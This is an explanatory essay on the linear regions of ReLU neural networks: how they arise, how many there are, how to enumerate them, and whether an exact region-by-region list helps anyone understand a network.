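# Why a complete region-by-region description of a neural network need not yield understanding

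## What is a region-by-region description of a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". Training adjusts the constants until the outputs are good enough on a set of examples. Nobody writes down a rule for telling cats from dogs, so the engineers end up with a function that works but usually have no account of how it works.

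Mechanistic interpretability is a research field that tries to recover the algorithm a trained network carries out from its constants and intermediate results. Researchers seem to have an advantage with ReLU networks, a large family of networks that divide the space of possible inputs into flat-sided regions. Within each region, the network's output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. In principle, one could list every region with its formula and have an exact description of what the network computes. It is much less clear whether a person with that list would understand the network.

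### Units, layers and patterns

The smallest part of a network is the unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a constant (a weight), adds up the results, and adds one more constant (the bias) to get a total, z. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then outputs max(0, z), which is z when z is positive (the unit is "on") and 0 otherwise (the unit is "off").

A layer is a set of units that all take the same inputs, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers before the last are called hidden layers. The last layer usually skips the max step and outputs its totals directly. For an input x, a layer's totals are Wx + b, where W is the grid of the layer's weights, with one row per unit, and b is the list of its biases. A function of this form is called an affine map. Affine maps are among the simplest functions of many variables, because raising one input by 1 changes the output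 by the same amount wherever one starts.

Affine maps also stack without producing anything new, because an affine map of an affine map is affine. Everything interesting in a ReLU network therefore comes from the max step, and the absolute value of a number shows how:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

One example is a network with one input, x, and two hidden units. When x is positive, the first unit is on, the second is off, and the output is x. When x is negative, the states swap and the output is −x. The network therefore has two regions, each with its own formula, and the graph of its output bends at zero, where the units switch.

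The activation pattern of an input is the string of 1s and 0s that records which hidden units are on or off. Here the pattern is 10 to the right of zero and 01 to the left. At exactly zero both units output 0, so that point has its own pattern, 00. This hardly matters for |x|, since both formulas give the right answer at zero, but such points and lines complicate counting regions.

### Why one pattern means one formula

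If the activation pattern is known, the max step just multiplies each unit's total by 1 if the unit is on and by 0 if it is off. For a whole layer, this is multiplication by a diagonal matrix D, which has the layer's 1s and 0s down its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The layer's output is therefore D(Wx + b).

With two hidden layers, the network as a whole becomes

W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

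and multiplying out the brackets gives one matrix and one constant:

- matrix: W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁
- constant: W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃

More layers only make the products longer. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) writes a ReLU network of any depth in this way, and Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, used the same substitution in OpenBox, a method for finding the formula that applies to a given input. But D₁ and D₂ depend on x. A different input may switch some units on or off, which changes the diagonal matrices and therefore the formula.

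A formula holds at least for all inputs that share the same pattern, and this set is defined by linear inequalities. For each unit in the first hidden layer, the total must be above zero if the unit is on, and at or below zero if it is off. That total is an affine function of x, so the condition is a linear inequality, satisfied by all inputs on one side of a flat boundary. The second layer's totals are not affine functions of x in general, but they are once the first layer's states are known, by the collapse just described. Its units therefore contribute linear inequalities too, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) counts one inequality per hidden unit, whatever the depth.

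A region is the set of inputs that satisfy all of these inequalities. Each inequality holds on one side of a flat boundary. That side is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it, and the intersection of convex sets is also convex. Every region is therefore a convex polygon in two dimensions or a convex polytope in more, and it may extend to infinity.

The regions together can still form an intricate pattern. A blog post from the trading firm Jane Street shows this for small networks with two inputs. Eight units in the first layer give eight straight lines across the plane. A boundary from the second layer is straight until it meets one of those lines, where it bends because the formula feeding the second layer changes. More generally, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that, apart from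 exceptional settings of the weights, a unit's boundary can bend only where it meets the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer.

The formulas for two neighbouring regions also agree along the face they share. On that boundary some unit's total is exactly 0, so multiplying it by 1 or by 0 gives the same result. *ReLU Neural Networks, Polyhedral Decompositions, and Persistent Homology* (2023) includes this agreement in its list of basic properties. A ReLU network's output therefore never jumps at a boundary, though its slope can change abruptly there.

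### A network small enough to do by hand

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give an example with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three units each. All the biases are zero. The first layer computes

- u₁ = ReLU(x)
- u₂ = ReLU(y)
- u₃ = ReLU(−y)

The second layer computes

- v₁ = ReLU(−u₁ + u₂ − u₃)
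- v₂ = ReLU(u₂)
- v₃ = ReLU(u₃)

and the output is v₁ − v₂ + v₃.

In the pattern 110110, the first two units of each layer are on and the third is off. For the first layer, this means x > 0, y > 0 and −y ≤ 0, where the third condition follows from the second. The layer therefore outputs x, y and 0, which make the second layer's totals −x + y, y and 0. The pattern requires the first two totals to be above zero and the third not to be, so y > x and, again, y > 0. The region is therefore the wedge where x > 0 and y > x.

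On this wedge v₁ = −x + y, v₂ = y and v₃ = 0, so the output is (−x + y) − y + 0 = −x. For example, at the input (2, 5) the first layer gives 2, 5, 0 and the second gives 3, 5, 0, so the output is 3 − 5 + 0 = −2, which matches the formula.

Repeating this for every pattern that occurs yields the whole region list.

| Activation pattern | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 010110 | x ≤ 0, y > 0 | 0 |
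| 110110 | x > 0, y > x | −x |
| 110010 | x > 0, 0 < y ≤ x | −y |
| 101001 | x > 0, y < 0 | −y |
| 001001 | x ≤ 0, y < 0 | −y |
| 100000 | x > 0, y = 0 | 0 |
| 000000 | x ≤ 0, y = 0 | 0 |

Six units allow 64 strings of 0s and 1s, but most of them cannot occur. For example, a string that starts with 011 would require y and −y to both be positive.

This network also has a shorter description. Since u₂ − u₃ and v₂ − v₃ always equal y, the output is ReLU(y − ReLU(x)) − y, which simplifies to max(−y, min(0, −x)). Both descriptions are exact, but a mechanical procedure produced the table, while finding the formula required someone to notice that both differences always equal y.

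### Seven regions, or three

The table has seven rows but only three different formulas, so the number of regions depends on how a region is defined. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in common use, no two of them equivalent. For this network, they give 7, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 3 regions.

The network has seven activation patterns. Two of them occur only on half-lines along the x-axis, which have no area, so the second definition excludes them and leaves five regions. Three of these five share the formula −y. Their patterns differ, but the differences don't affect the output. For instance, below the x-axis, u₁ switches on as x passes zero, but v₁, the only unit that receives its output, is off on both sides.

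The other four definitions depend only on the function, not on the units. Merging the three −y pieces gives one shape, the lower half of the plane plus the wedge between the positive x-axis and the diagonal. This shape spans 225 degrees around the origin, so it isn't convex. A definition that requires convex regions has to cut it in two, which gives four regions in total, while one that requires only connected regions gives three.

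The last three definitions give the same number of regions here but can differ elsewhere. One uses open sets, which leave out their own edges, and another uses closed sets, which include them. A closed region can extend into its neighbour along a thin slice where the two formulas give the same value. In the example, the region with output 0 continues along the positive x-axis, because −y is also 0 there. Such a slice can connect two areas that would otherwise count as separate regions. The loosest definition doesn't require a region to be connected and puts every place with the same formula into one region. For another function in the same paper, these three definitions give nine, eight and seven regions.

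Researchers have sometimes confused the definitions. Stargalla and colleagues sort 22 papers by the definitions they use and find some errors, including a 2022 algorithm by Wang that does not produce the kind of region its paper defines. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) explicitly assumes that regions defined by pattern and regions defined by formula coincide. It also notes that this can fail when a whole layer is off across several neighbouring regions, because all of them may then share one formula.

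For most networks, the two kinds of count are probably closer than the seven and three in the worked example. Hanin and Rolnick prove that for generic weights, meaning all but specially arranged ones, most activation regions have their own formulas, so the two counts are close. The worked example has specially arranged weights, with many equal to exactly zero and pairs of units that switch along the same line.

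The word "region" is best kept for a set of inputs that share an activation pattern, since the weights directly determine these sets. Merging regions with the same formula is a separate step that shortens the list, sometimes a lot, but still leaves a list of input sets and their formulas.

### What "complete" means

A region list is complete in the sense that it fixes the output for every possible input. To use it, one finds the row whose inequalities the input satisfies and applies that row's formula. The result equals the network's output with no error, even for inputs far from the training data. Chu and colleagues call this property exactness and define it as mathematical equivalence between the network and the description. Dropping the two half-lines from the table above would lose no information, since the neighbouring formulas already give the right value on the x-axis.

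The description is complete only with respect to the network's outputs. It is also complete only in principle, because for all but small networks the list of formulas is usually far too long to write down. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) calls the piecewise view an "unequivocally simple way to conceptualize what ReLU networks compute" and, in the same sentence, calls listing all the formulas "wildly impractical".

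### Which networks have an exact list

The collapse to one formula works for any unit whose response consists of straight pieces, not only ReLU. A leaky ReLU, for example, multiplies negative totals by a small constant such as 0.02 instead of 0, so the diagonal matrices hold 1s and 0.02s and the rest of the derivation is unchanged. *From Hard to Soft* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) also covers absolute-value units, max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several numbers) and skip connections (which carry a layer's input past it and add it back in). Image classifiers often finish with a softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into probabilities. The region list then covers the scores that go into the softmax, which does not change which score is highest.

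Most current language models fall outside this class. Many of them use smooth units instead of ReLU. The baseline models in *ParGLU* (2026), a study of language-model design, use SwiGLU layers, which *When Metrics Disagree* (2026) describes as multiplying a linear function by a smooth gate. A smooth curve has no straight pieces, so no single affine formula is exactly right over any stretch of inputs.

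Balestriero and Baraniuk show how part of the region-by-region description carries over to smooth units. A ReLU unit chooses between two formulas, 0 and z. Their soft version mixes the two, giving the formula z a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and the formula 0 the remainder. The output is z/(1 + e^(−z)), which is a smooth unit already in use, called the sigmoid gated linear unit. At z = 3 it outputs about 2.86, close to ReLU's 3. At z = 0.5 it outputs about 0.31 where ReLU outputs 0.5, and there it makes little sense to ask which region the input is in, because it belongs to both with probabilities given by the weights.

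Attention, the part of a language model that moves information between positions in a text, is harder to describe this way. For each position, it scores all the positions for relevance, converts the scores into weights with a softmax, and returns the weighted average of the vectors stored there. In *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, Su and Liu (2026) count regions exactly for a hardened version in which the top-scoring position takes all the weight. They note that the output of real attention is generally not affine on any open set of inputs, however small, but they bound its distance from the hardened output. At the standard setting, this distance is at most D(N − 1)e^(−δ), where N is the number of positions, δ is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, and D is the largest distance between the top-scoring position's vector and any other.

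With 1,000 positions and a lead of 10, the bound is under 5 percent of D, so the hardened picture is a good approximation. With a lead of 5, the bound is more than six times D and guarantees nothing, since an average of the vectors can't be further than D from the winner anyway. Su and Liu also hold fixed the vectors against which the scores are computed. In a working model those vectors also depend on the text, so each score is a product of two quantities that both vary with the input, and the boundaries are no longer flat. Black, Sharkey and colleagues list this multiplication across positions among the open problems in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022).

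A region-by-region description of a ReLU network is exact, so these networks are the favourable case for anyone who hopes to understand a network through its regions. Black and colleagues, who argued for this approach, write that regions give a "complete description of the input-output map", but that this has not so far let them break a network down into features (the properties of an input that the network represents and uses) that can each be understood separately. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version, *Interpreting neural networks through the polytope lens*, pointed out that the mathematics holds just as well for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, so being true is not enough to make the description illuminating.

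The claim to test is that someone could have a complete list of a ReLU network's regions, with the correct boundaries and formula for each, and still not understand the network. If so, a more accurate description would not help, because the list already gives the correct output for every input.

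## How many regions are there, and can they all be listed?

The six-unit network in the worked example has seven regions, so a person can write out its table by hand. This quickly becomes impossible for larger networks, because the number of regions grows with the number of units, at a rate that depends mostly on how many inputs the network takes.

### One hidden layer

With one hidden layer, each unit contributes one flat boundary, so counting regions means counting the pieces into which n flat cuts divide a space. When there are two inputs, the cuts are lines in a plane. A new line that crosses k earlier lines falls into k + 1 segments, and each segment splits one existing piece in two. If every new line crosses all the earlier ones at fresh points, the number of pieces goes 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on. For n units and d inputs, the maximum is

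C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, take this formula from a 1975 result by Zaslavsky. Generic weights reach the maximum exactly.

For 100 units and 10 inputs, the sum is about 19 trillion regions. Once there are at least as many inputs as units, the sum equals 2^n, so every string of 0s and 1s can occur as an activation pattern. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so a layer of 100 units reading it can have 2^100 regions, about 1.3 × 10^30. With a single output, such a network has 78,601 weights and biases, which fit in a file of a few hundred kilobytes. A computer printing a billion rows of the region list per second would need about 40 trillion years to finish.

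### Several hidden layers

With few inputs, extra layers can raise the maximum enormously. Serra and colleagues quote a lower bound that Montúfar and colleagues proved in 2014. For L layers of n units each, with n at least as large as d, some choice of weights gives at least

⌊n/d⌋^(d(L−1)) × [C(n,0) + … + C(n,d)]

regions, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. Take two inputs and five layers of ten units. Then ⌊10/2⌋ = 5, the first factor is 5^8 = 390,625, and the second is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. The product is 21,875,000 regions, from a network with 481 weights and biases.

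The construction behind the bound gives each input its own five units per layer. In the first layer, these units produce a zigzag of five straight stretches, each covering the whole range from 0 to 1. The next layer therefore produces a complete zigzag inside every stretch, so two layers make 25 stretches and four layers make 625. With two inputs, that gives 625 × 625 squares, and the ten units of the last layer cut each square into 56 pieces.

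Serra and colleagues got six stretches out of five units by reversing the direction of one unit. The same network's maximum number of regions is therefore at least 94,058,496, and their upper bound is 56^5, about 551 million. A network with a single hidden layer of 120 units also has 481 weights and biases, but it has at most 7,261 regions.

The advantage of depth disappears when a network has more inputs than units. Serra and colleagues prove that a single layer can then have more regions than the same units spread evenly over several layers. Image networks with only a few dozen or a few hundred units meet this condition.

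### How many regions do trained networks have?

The figures so far are maxima, and deep networks get near them only with carefully chosen weights. Hanin and Rolnick proved that at initialisation, when the weights are random, the average number of regions in a fixed box of inputs is at most of the order of N^d, where N is the total number of hidden units and d is the number of inputs. The number of layers does not appear in the bound. In their experiments, the count also stayed near this level during training, even when networks were trained to memorise their data. For 50 units and two inputs, N^d is 2,500, compared with the 94 million regions that special weights can produce.

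Fan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes*, call this gap a "high-capacity-low-reality phenomenon". They add that the regions of ordinary networks have simple shapes, with few faces relative to the number of units.

More recent counts agree with Hanin and Rolnick. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, trained small networks to separate three clusters of points and then found every region. The table shows their averages for networks with four inputs and layers of 16 units, alongside two numbers derived from the formulas above.

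| Hidden layers of 16 units | Average regions after training | Regions of one generic layer with as many units | Regions that special weights can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 2,517 |
| 2 | 42,243 | 41,449 | 1,573,125 |
| 3 | about 223,000 | 213,053 | about 983 million |
| 4 | about 624,000 | 679,121 | about 615 billion |

The trained four-layer networks had about one millionth of the maximum number of regions their architecture allows. They had roughly as many as a single layer of 64 units, as expected from a bound that does not depend on depth.

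This bound helps with listing the regions only when there are few inputs, because the number of inputs, d, is the exponent in N^d. For 1,000 units and 784 inputs, N^d is 10^2352. That is weaker than the trivial bound of about 10^301, the number of strings of a thousand 0s and 1s. "Few" in Hanin and Rolnick's title means few compared with a very large maximum.

Exact counts for image classifiers exist only for tiny networks. Serra and colleagues trained networks with 22 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, ten for each of the 21 ways to split the units between two layers. To count the regions, they wrote each network as linear constraints with one yes-or-no variable per unit, then used an optimisation program to count the combinations of values that some image could produce.

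Their theory caps these counts at 23 regions when the first layer has one unit, at 2,449,868 when each layer has eleven, and at 4,194,303 when the first layer has 21. A narrow first layer limits the count because later layers receive only a few numbers. The measured counts showed a similar imbalance, depending on which layer had more units. Counting the regions took about 450,000 times as long for the slowest split of units between layers as for the fastest.

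Drammis, Berwick and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions*, report enumerating over a hundred million regions in a network trained to classify 15 kinds of handwritten character. Of the networks they describe, only those with two layers of 15 units can have that many, and Serra and colleagues' upper bound for that shape is about 614 million. So a trained network with 30 hidden units had at least 16 percent of the maximum. That is hardly few, which suggests that the reassuring results for two to five inputs do not carry over to images.

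Each row of the list is also almost as long as a list of the network's own parameters, even without the region's boundaries. For 28-by-28 images and 15 outputs, the formula for one region contains 15 × 785 = 11,775 numbers, while the whole network has 12,255 weights and biases.

### How a program finds every region

One method starts in a single region and walks to its neighbours. Gaines and Bi describe a version of it:

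1. Run any input through the network and record its activation pattern.
2. Work out the inequalities for that pattern, one per hidden unit.
3. Find which inequalities form real walls of the region. Many are redundant, because the others already imply them.
4. For each wall, flip the state of its unit in the pattern. This gives the pattern of the region on the other side.
5. Add any new patterns to a queue, and repeat until the queue is empty.

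The third step is the main one. To test an inequality, the program loosens it slightly and checks whether any point now breaks the original limit while still satisfying all the other inequalities. If such a point exists, only this inequality excluded it, so the inequality is a wall. This check is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

Gaines and Bi prove that, for generic weights, a region has at most 2d walls on average, however wide or deep the network is. In their largest complete searches, which averaged 5.03 million regions, even the two most distant regions were only about 71 walls apart.

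The method assumes that crossing a wall flips one unit, but this is not always true in the worked example from the previous section. A search starting in the wedge 110110 finds 010110 across one wall and 110010 across the other. But four units switch at once between 110010 and the lower half of the plane. Three of the inequalities there describe the same line, so each is redundant given the other two, and the program detects no wall. The search would stop after finding three regions and miss everything below the x-axis.

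Generic weights avoid this problem, but some useful networks don't have them. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) enumerate the regions of networks that help to prove that a control system settles to a resting point. Many boundaries in these networks pass through the origin. Their program handles such cases, and they report that it enumerates regions over 150 times faster than competing tools.

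Another method, from Balestriero and LeCun's *Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions* (2024), finds the regions layer by layer. It goes through the first layer's units one at a time. If a unit's boundary crosses the current region, the program splits the region in two and continues with both parts; otherwise it moves on to the next unit. Inside each resulting region, the second layer's boundaries are flat, so the same procedure can split the region further.

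In an example from Gaines and Bi, three first-layer units divide the plane into seven regions. The boundary of one second-layer unit then bends into a closed ring that splits six of those regions in two, bringing the total to thirteen.

The layered method is easy to split among many computers because each first-layer region can be searched independently. Drammis and colleagues used 99 worker processes, which made the search about a hundred times faster on their smallest networks. They also found that adding two units to each layer multiplied both the number of regions and the running time by about ten. At that rate, a program 150 times faster could handle only about four more units per layer in the same time.

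Their 2024 total of 100 million regions is still well above the 5 million that Gaines and Bi reached in 2026 for a network with five inputs and four layers of 16 units. Gaines and Bi also tried a network with eight inputs and 128 hidden units that predicts Californian house prices, but they gave up on a complete list at 8 million regions.

Even a finished list may miss a few regions. A generic layer of 16 units on five inputs has exactly 6,885 regions, but Gaines and Bi report an average of 6,884.87, so a few of their searches must have missed some. Rounding errors are the likely cause, since the program has to decide whether extremely thin regions exist.

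### What "linear" running time means

Balestriero and LeCun state that the cost of their method grows linearly with the number of inputs and with the number of regions. This is a real improvement on the usual alternative, which was to try random inputs and record the patterns that turned up. In one test with two inputs and 128 units, random sampling found every region in the same running time. With eight inputs it found only 35 percent of the 386,566 regions that the new method listed. (A generic layer of that shape has about 1.5 trillion regions over the whole input space, so even the larger count must leave most of them out.)

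In the essay *On polytopes*, Dmitry Vaintrob objects that calling a running time "linear" in the number of regions hides the difficulty. The number of regions is usually exponential in the number of inputs, so a running time proportional to it is exponential too. Vaintrob compares this to calling an algorithm that takes n log(n) steps "logarithmic in n", which ignores the remaining factor of n.

Vaintrob's example is about the simplest possible network, a single layer that applies ReLU to each of its d input coordinates separately. Two input vectors are in the same region when their corresponding coordinates have the same signs, so there are 2^d regions. For d = 784, that is about 10^236. No algorithm can list them all in fewer than 2^d steps, because writing the list alone takes that many.

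Both sides are right about the running time. Computer scientists often judge a listing algorithm by its running time relative to the length of its output, and the method does well by that standard, but the output may still be too long to produce. Vaintrob goes too far in claiming that no condition short of a fully linear network makes the problem easier. A 22-unit network with only one unit in its first layer has at most 23 regions, however many pixels the image has. But a network that passes an image through a single unit can't be expected to recognize digits well.

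### Is there a shortcut to the number?

For one layer of generic weights, it is easy to count the regions without listing them, since the formula gives the number. In general, counting them is very unlikely to be easy, because Stargalla and colleagues prove that it is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, under all six definitions of a region. The class #P contains problems of counting the solutions to a puzzle, where each proposed solution is easy to check. If a #P-hard problem such as counting regions could be solved fast, so could every problem in that class.

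This doesn't contradict the formula, because the hard cases have special weights. Consider three inputs and three units, with totals x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₁ − x₃. Three generic planes would divide the space into eight regions, but here two of the eight on/off patterns are impossible. For example, if x₁ is larger than x₂ and x₂ is larger than x₃, then x₁ must be larger than x₃. Six regions remain, one for each order of the three inputs. One can build a similar network from any graph, with a unit for each edge. Counting its regions then means counting the ways to put an arrow on every edge without creating a loop, a problem known to be #P-complete.

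With more layers, even estimating the number of regions can be hard. Stargalla and colleagues start from a logical formula and build a network whose output is zero except for a small bump near each assignment of true and false that satisfies the formula. If no assignment satisfies it, the output is zero everywhere and there is one region. With three or more hidden layers, they can make each satisfying assignment add 2^n regions, where n is the number of inputs. The count is then either 1 or at least 2^n + 1, so even a very crude estimate would be enough to decide whether the formula can be satisfied, which is NP-hard. They prove a somewhat weaker result for two hidden layers.

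These estimation results apply to the four definitions that depend only on the network's function. The proofs do not cover regions defined by activation pattern, and it remains open whether estimating the number of these regions is equally hard.

The paper also gives running-time bounds for networks with two or more hidden layers, under the same four definitions. According to these bounds, no algorithm can count the regions in 2^o(n) steps, which would be substantially faster than exponential in the number of inputs. The bounds assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, so the bounds are no longer supported.

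The NP-hardness and #P-hardness results still hold, because they compare region counting with other problems and do not depend on how long 3-SAT takes. A polynomial-time method would still imply that P equals NP, which is still an open question. The refutation also does not affect Vaintrob's example, where the length of the list alone sets the minimum time.

### Two different objections

A critic might object to region lists because nobody can produce them, or because they would not help a person who had them. The large number of regions supports only the first objection. That objection is very strong for an ordinary image classifier but fails for small networks with a few inputs. Better algorithms and more computers also make it possible to list slightly more regions.

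The objection about usefulness does not depend on computing power. If it is right, a person could have all five million rows for one of Gaines and Bi's networks, confirm that each is correct, and still not understand what the network does. Since those lists exist, people can examine this claim on real cases.

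## What can be learned from a list of regions?

Most methods for explaining a neural network's decisions are approximations. The popular method LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, runs them through the network and fits a simple linear model to the results. That model's weights serve as the explanation, but they are not guaranteed to match what the network does. Region lists avoid this problem because a ReLU network is already a linear model around almost every input, so one can compute the explanation from the network's own weights, with no fitting and no error.

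### Exact explanations of single decisions

Chu and colleagues want explanations to be consistent as well as exact, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations. Their OpenBox method finds the formula for an image, and the formula's coefficients show how much each pixel counts towards each class. The inequalities for the region's walls also use weighted sums of pixels, and they show why this formula applies and not another.

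The OpenBox paper tested the method on networks with ten hidden units that classify 28-by-28 images as ankle boots or bags, or as coats or pullovers. On 600 test images per task, OpenBox's predictions always equalled the network's. LIME's were far off for coats and pullovers, and some of its "probabilities" fell outside the range from 0 to 1. About half of the images had exactly the same OpenBox explanation as their nearest neighbour because both lay in the same region, but OpenBox does not guarantee identical explanations for images in different regions.

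The regions also showed how one of the boot-and-bag networks behaves as a whole. Its 8,000 training images fall into three regions. One region holds 7,988 of them, and the other two hold nine boots and three bags. The network therefore acts as a single linear classifier on all but twelve of its training images, which would be hard to see from the weights.

An unusual training rule kept that network's weights non-negative and pushed many of them to zero. With ordinary training, Chu and colleagues concede, the coefficients for coats and pullovers are "cluttered" and may be hard to understand. The rule made them much clearer and lowered accuracy on test images only from 86.8 to 86.7 percent. But it produced a different network, so someone who has to explain the ordinarily trained one still has only its cluttered coefficients.

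### Networks as decision trees

One can also arrange a region list as a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions ending in an answer. In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, Aytekin (2022) turns each hidden unit into the question of whether its total is above zero. The answers for one layer determine the questions for the next. Each possible path through the tree is an activation pattern and ends in the formula for that region. In *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, Villani and McBurney (2023) prove that every feedforward ReLU network has an exact tree of this kind.

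Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units (leaky ReLUs) to compute x² for inputs between −2.5 and 2.5. Four yes-or-no questions about x give 16 endpoints, but only five can be reached. For example, if x is below −1.16, it cannot also be above 0.32, so any endpoint that requires both is impossible.

| Inputs | Output |
|---|---|
| x < −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
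| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| x > 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

A person can learn a lot from these rows. Aytekin points out that the boundaries are not symmetric around zero, although x² is, and that the network must lose accuracy far from zero, where its output continues in a straight line. At x = 10, the last row gives about 32 instead of 100. The output is also negative between roughly −0.12 and 0.21, although a square cannot be negative. But all of these observations depend on comparing the table with x², which the reader knew about beforehand. Someone given the table but not the network's purpose would first have to guess that the network was meant to produce a parabola.

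Aytekin notes that the tree for a network with 64 units in its first layer would have at least 2^64 branches before any pruning, which is "already intractable". Jaakkola and Lee describe the same ratio in *Locally Constant Networks*, for a related type of network whose output is constant on each region. In such a network, M units are enough to represent a tree with 2^M endpoints because the branches share parameters. Writing out the tree removes this sharing and repeats the same weights in many branches.

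Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, avoid most of this growth by building only the branches that some training input uses. Extrapolating from smaller tests, they estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes, compared with about 6 × 10^49 years for an earlier exact method. They still call the trees "possibly too complex to understand", because each question depends on many inputs at once, so they use the trees to calculate how important each input is. In cases with a known right answer, only their scores matched it, while popular methods such as LIME did not. This is good evidence for exactness, though they add that "importance" has more than one reasonable meaning.

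*A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) studies turning trees into networks, so the gap in its title is not a limit on turning networks into trees. An ordinary decision tree tests one input at a time ("is income above 40,000?") and gives a fixed answer within each box-shaped area, so its output jumps at the edges. Kumar measures the complexity of networks with one hidden layer by a quantity that, for a function of one input, roughly adds up all the changes in slope. A jump makes this quantity infinite. A network of this kind can still reproduce the tree's yes-or-no decisions if a cutoff is applied to a smoother score.

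A network can still be turned into a tree, but the result differs from the trees known for being readable. Those trees divide the inputs into boxes and give a fixed answer in each, whereas a tree made from a network has slanted boundaries and a separate formula at every endpoint.

### Almost one formula per customer

*Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) presents Aletheia, a toolkit developed partly for banks, whose regulators expect them to be able to explain their models. Aletheia runs the training data through a network, collects the activation patterns that occur and computes the formula for each.

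| Task | Training rows | Inputs | Formulas | Regions with a single row or a single class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two noisy circles | 1,600 | 2 | 530 | 84.9% |
| Boston house prices | about 400 | 13 | 155 | 52.9% |
| Credit applications | about 7,900 | 35 | 7,423 | 98.2% |

These lists, like OpenBox's, are incomplete because they omit every region that contains no training data. A new applicant may well fall in one of the omitted regions, and someone then has to compute another formula.

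Even so, the credit list is far longer than the network it is meant to explain. With 7,423 regions for about 7,900 rows, at least 6,900 of the regions must hold exactly one applicant. Each formula has 36 numbers, so the formulas alone contain about 267,000. That is over forty times the network's 6,401 weights and biases, and nearly as many as the roughly 276,000 numbers in the applicants' data, from which the network learned.

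The formula for a region with only one applicant is still exactly what the network computes there, but one applicant can't show whether the formula's slopes are sensible. Neither can a region where every applicant had the same outcome. Sudjianto and colleagues treat such regions as a sign of overfitting and call the reliability of their formulas questionable. Counting these regions therefore gives a useful warning about the network without requiring anyone to read the formulas.

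### Making the list readable

To get something a person can read, Aletheia merges regions in three steps:

1. Group regions that lie near each other and have similar coefficients.
2. Move groups with few training rows (fewer than 30, for example) into the nearest large group.
3. Fit a new linear model to the training data in each group.

Sudjianto and colleagues repeated this 100 times per task, and the table gives the averages. The score for the two classification tasks is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The score for house prices is the mean squared error, where lower is better.

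| Task | Formulas after merging | Network's test score | Merged model's test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two noisy circles | 9.4 | 0.917 | 0.872 |
| Boston house prices | 4.0 | 0.0074 | 0.0079 |
| Credit applications | 1.6 | 0.800 | 0.805 |

Merging made the circle model clearly worse, because approximating a circle takes many short straight pieces. In the credit task, one or two formulas did as well as the thousands they replaced. In one run, merging left Sudjianto and colleagues with a single logistic regression, a standard model that turns one weighted sum into a probability.

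Their case study on home loans shows the method at its best. A network with ten hidden units had 62 regions containing training data, and merging reduced them to three, which correspond roughly to borrowers with low, middling and high credit quality. For the weakest borrowers, the most important input is whether they have fallen behind on payments. For the strongest, it matters whether the loan dates from before or after the financial crisis. The AUC on test data rose from 0.832 to 0.839.

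That improvement also proves that the merged model is not a description of the network. An exact description would rank every loan as the network does, mistakes included, so its AUC would be identical. The third step fits the new formulas to the borrowers' actual outcomes, not to the network's predictions. We can therefore learn something about home loans from the three formulas, and that a simpler model would have been good enough, but not how the network reached its decisions. In these examples, Aletheia's exact list and its readable list are different lists.

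Sudjianto and Zhang, two of Aletheia's developers, seem to agree about the limits of the exact list. In *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (2021), they give sparse ReLU networks, whose training favours fewer regions, four out of four stars for explaining individual cases but only two and a half for explaining overall behaviour. They also write that fewer segments are better for interpretability.

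### Every deep network as a shallow one

In *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow*, Villani and Schoots (2023) turn the region list back into a network. They prove that any deep ReLU network has an equivalent network with only three hidden layers, and they call this equivalent transparent.

The first layer passes the input along and measures how much it violates each boundary condition. In the second layer, one unit per region adds up the violations of that region's conditions, so the total is zero only for the region that contains the input. The third layer computes every region's formula and subtracts infinity times that region's total. This sends every formula except the one for the input's region to minus infinity, and the ReLU turns those values into zeros.

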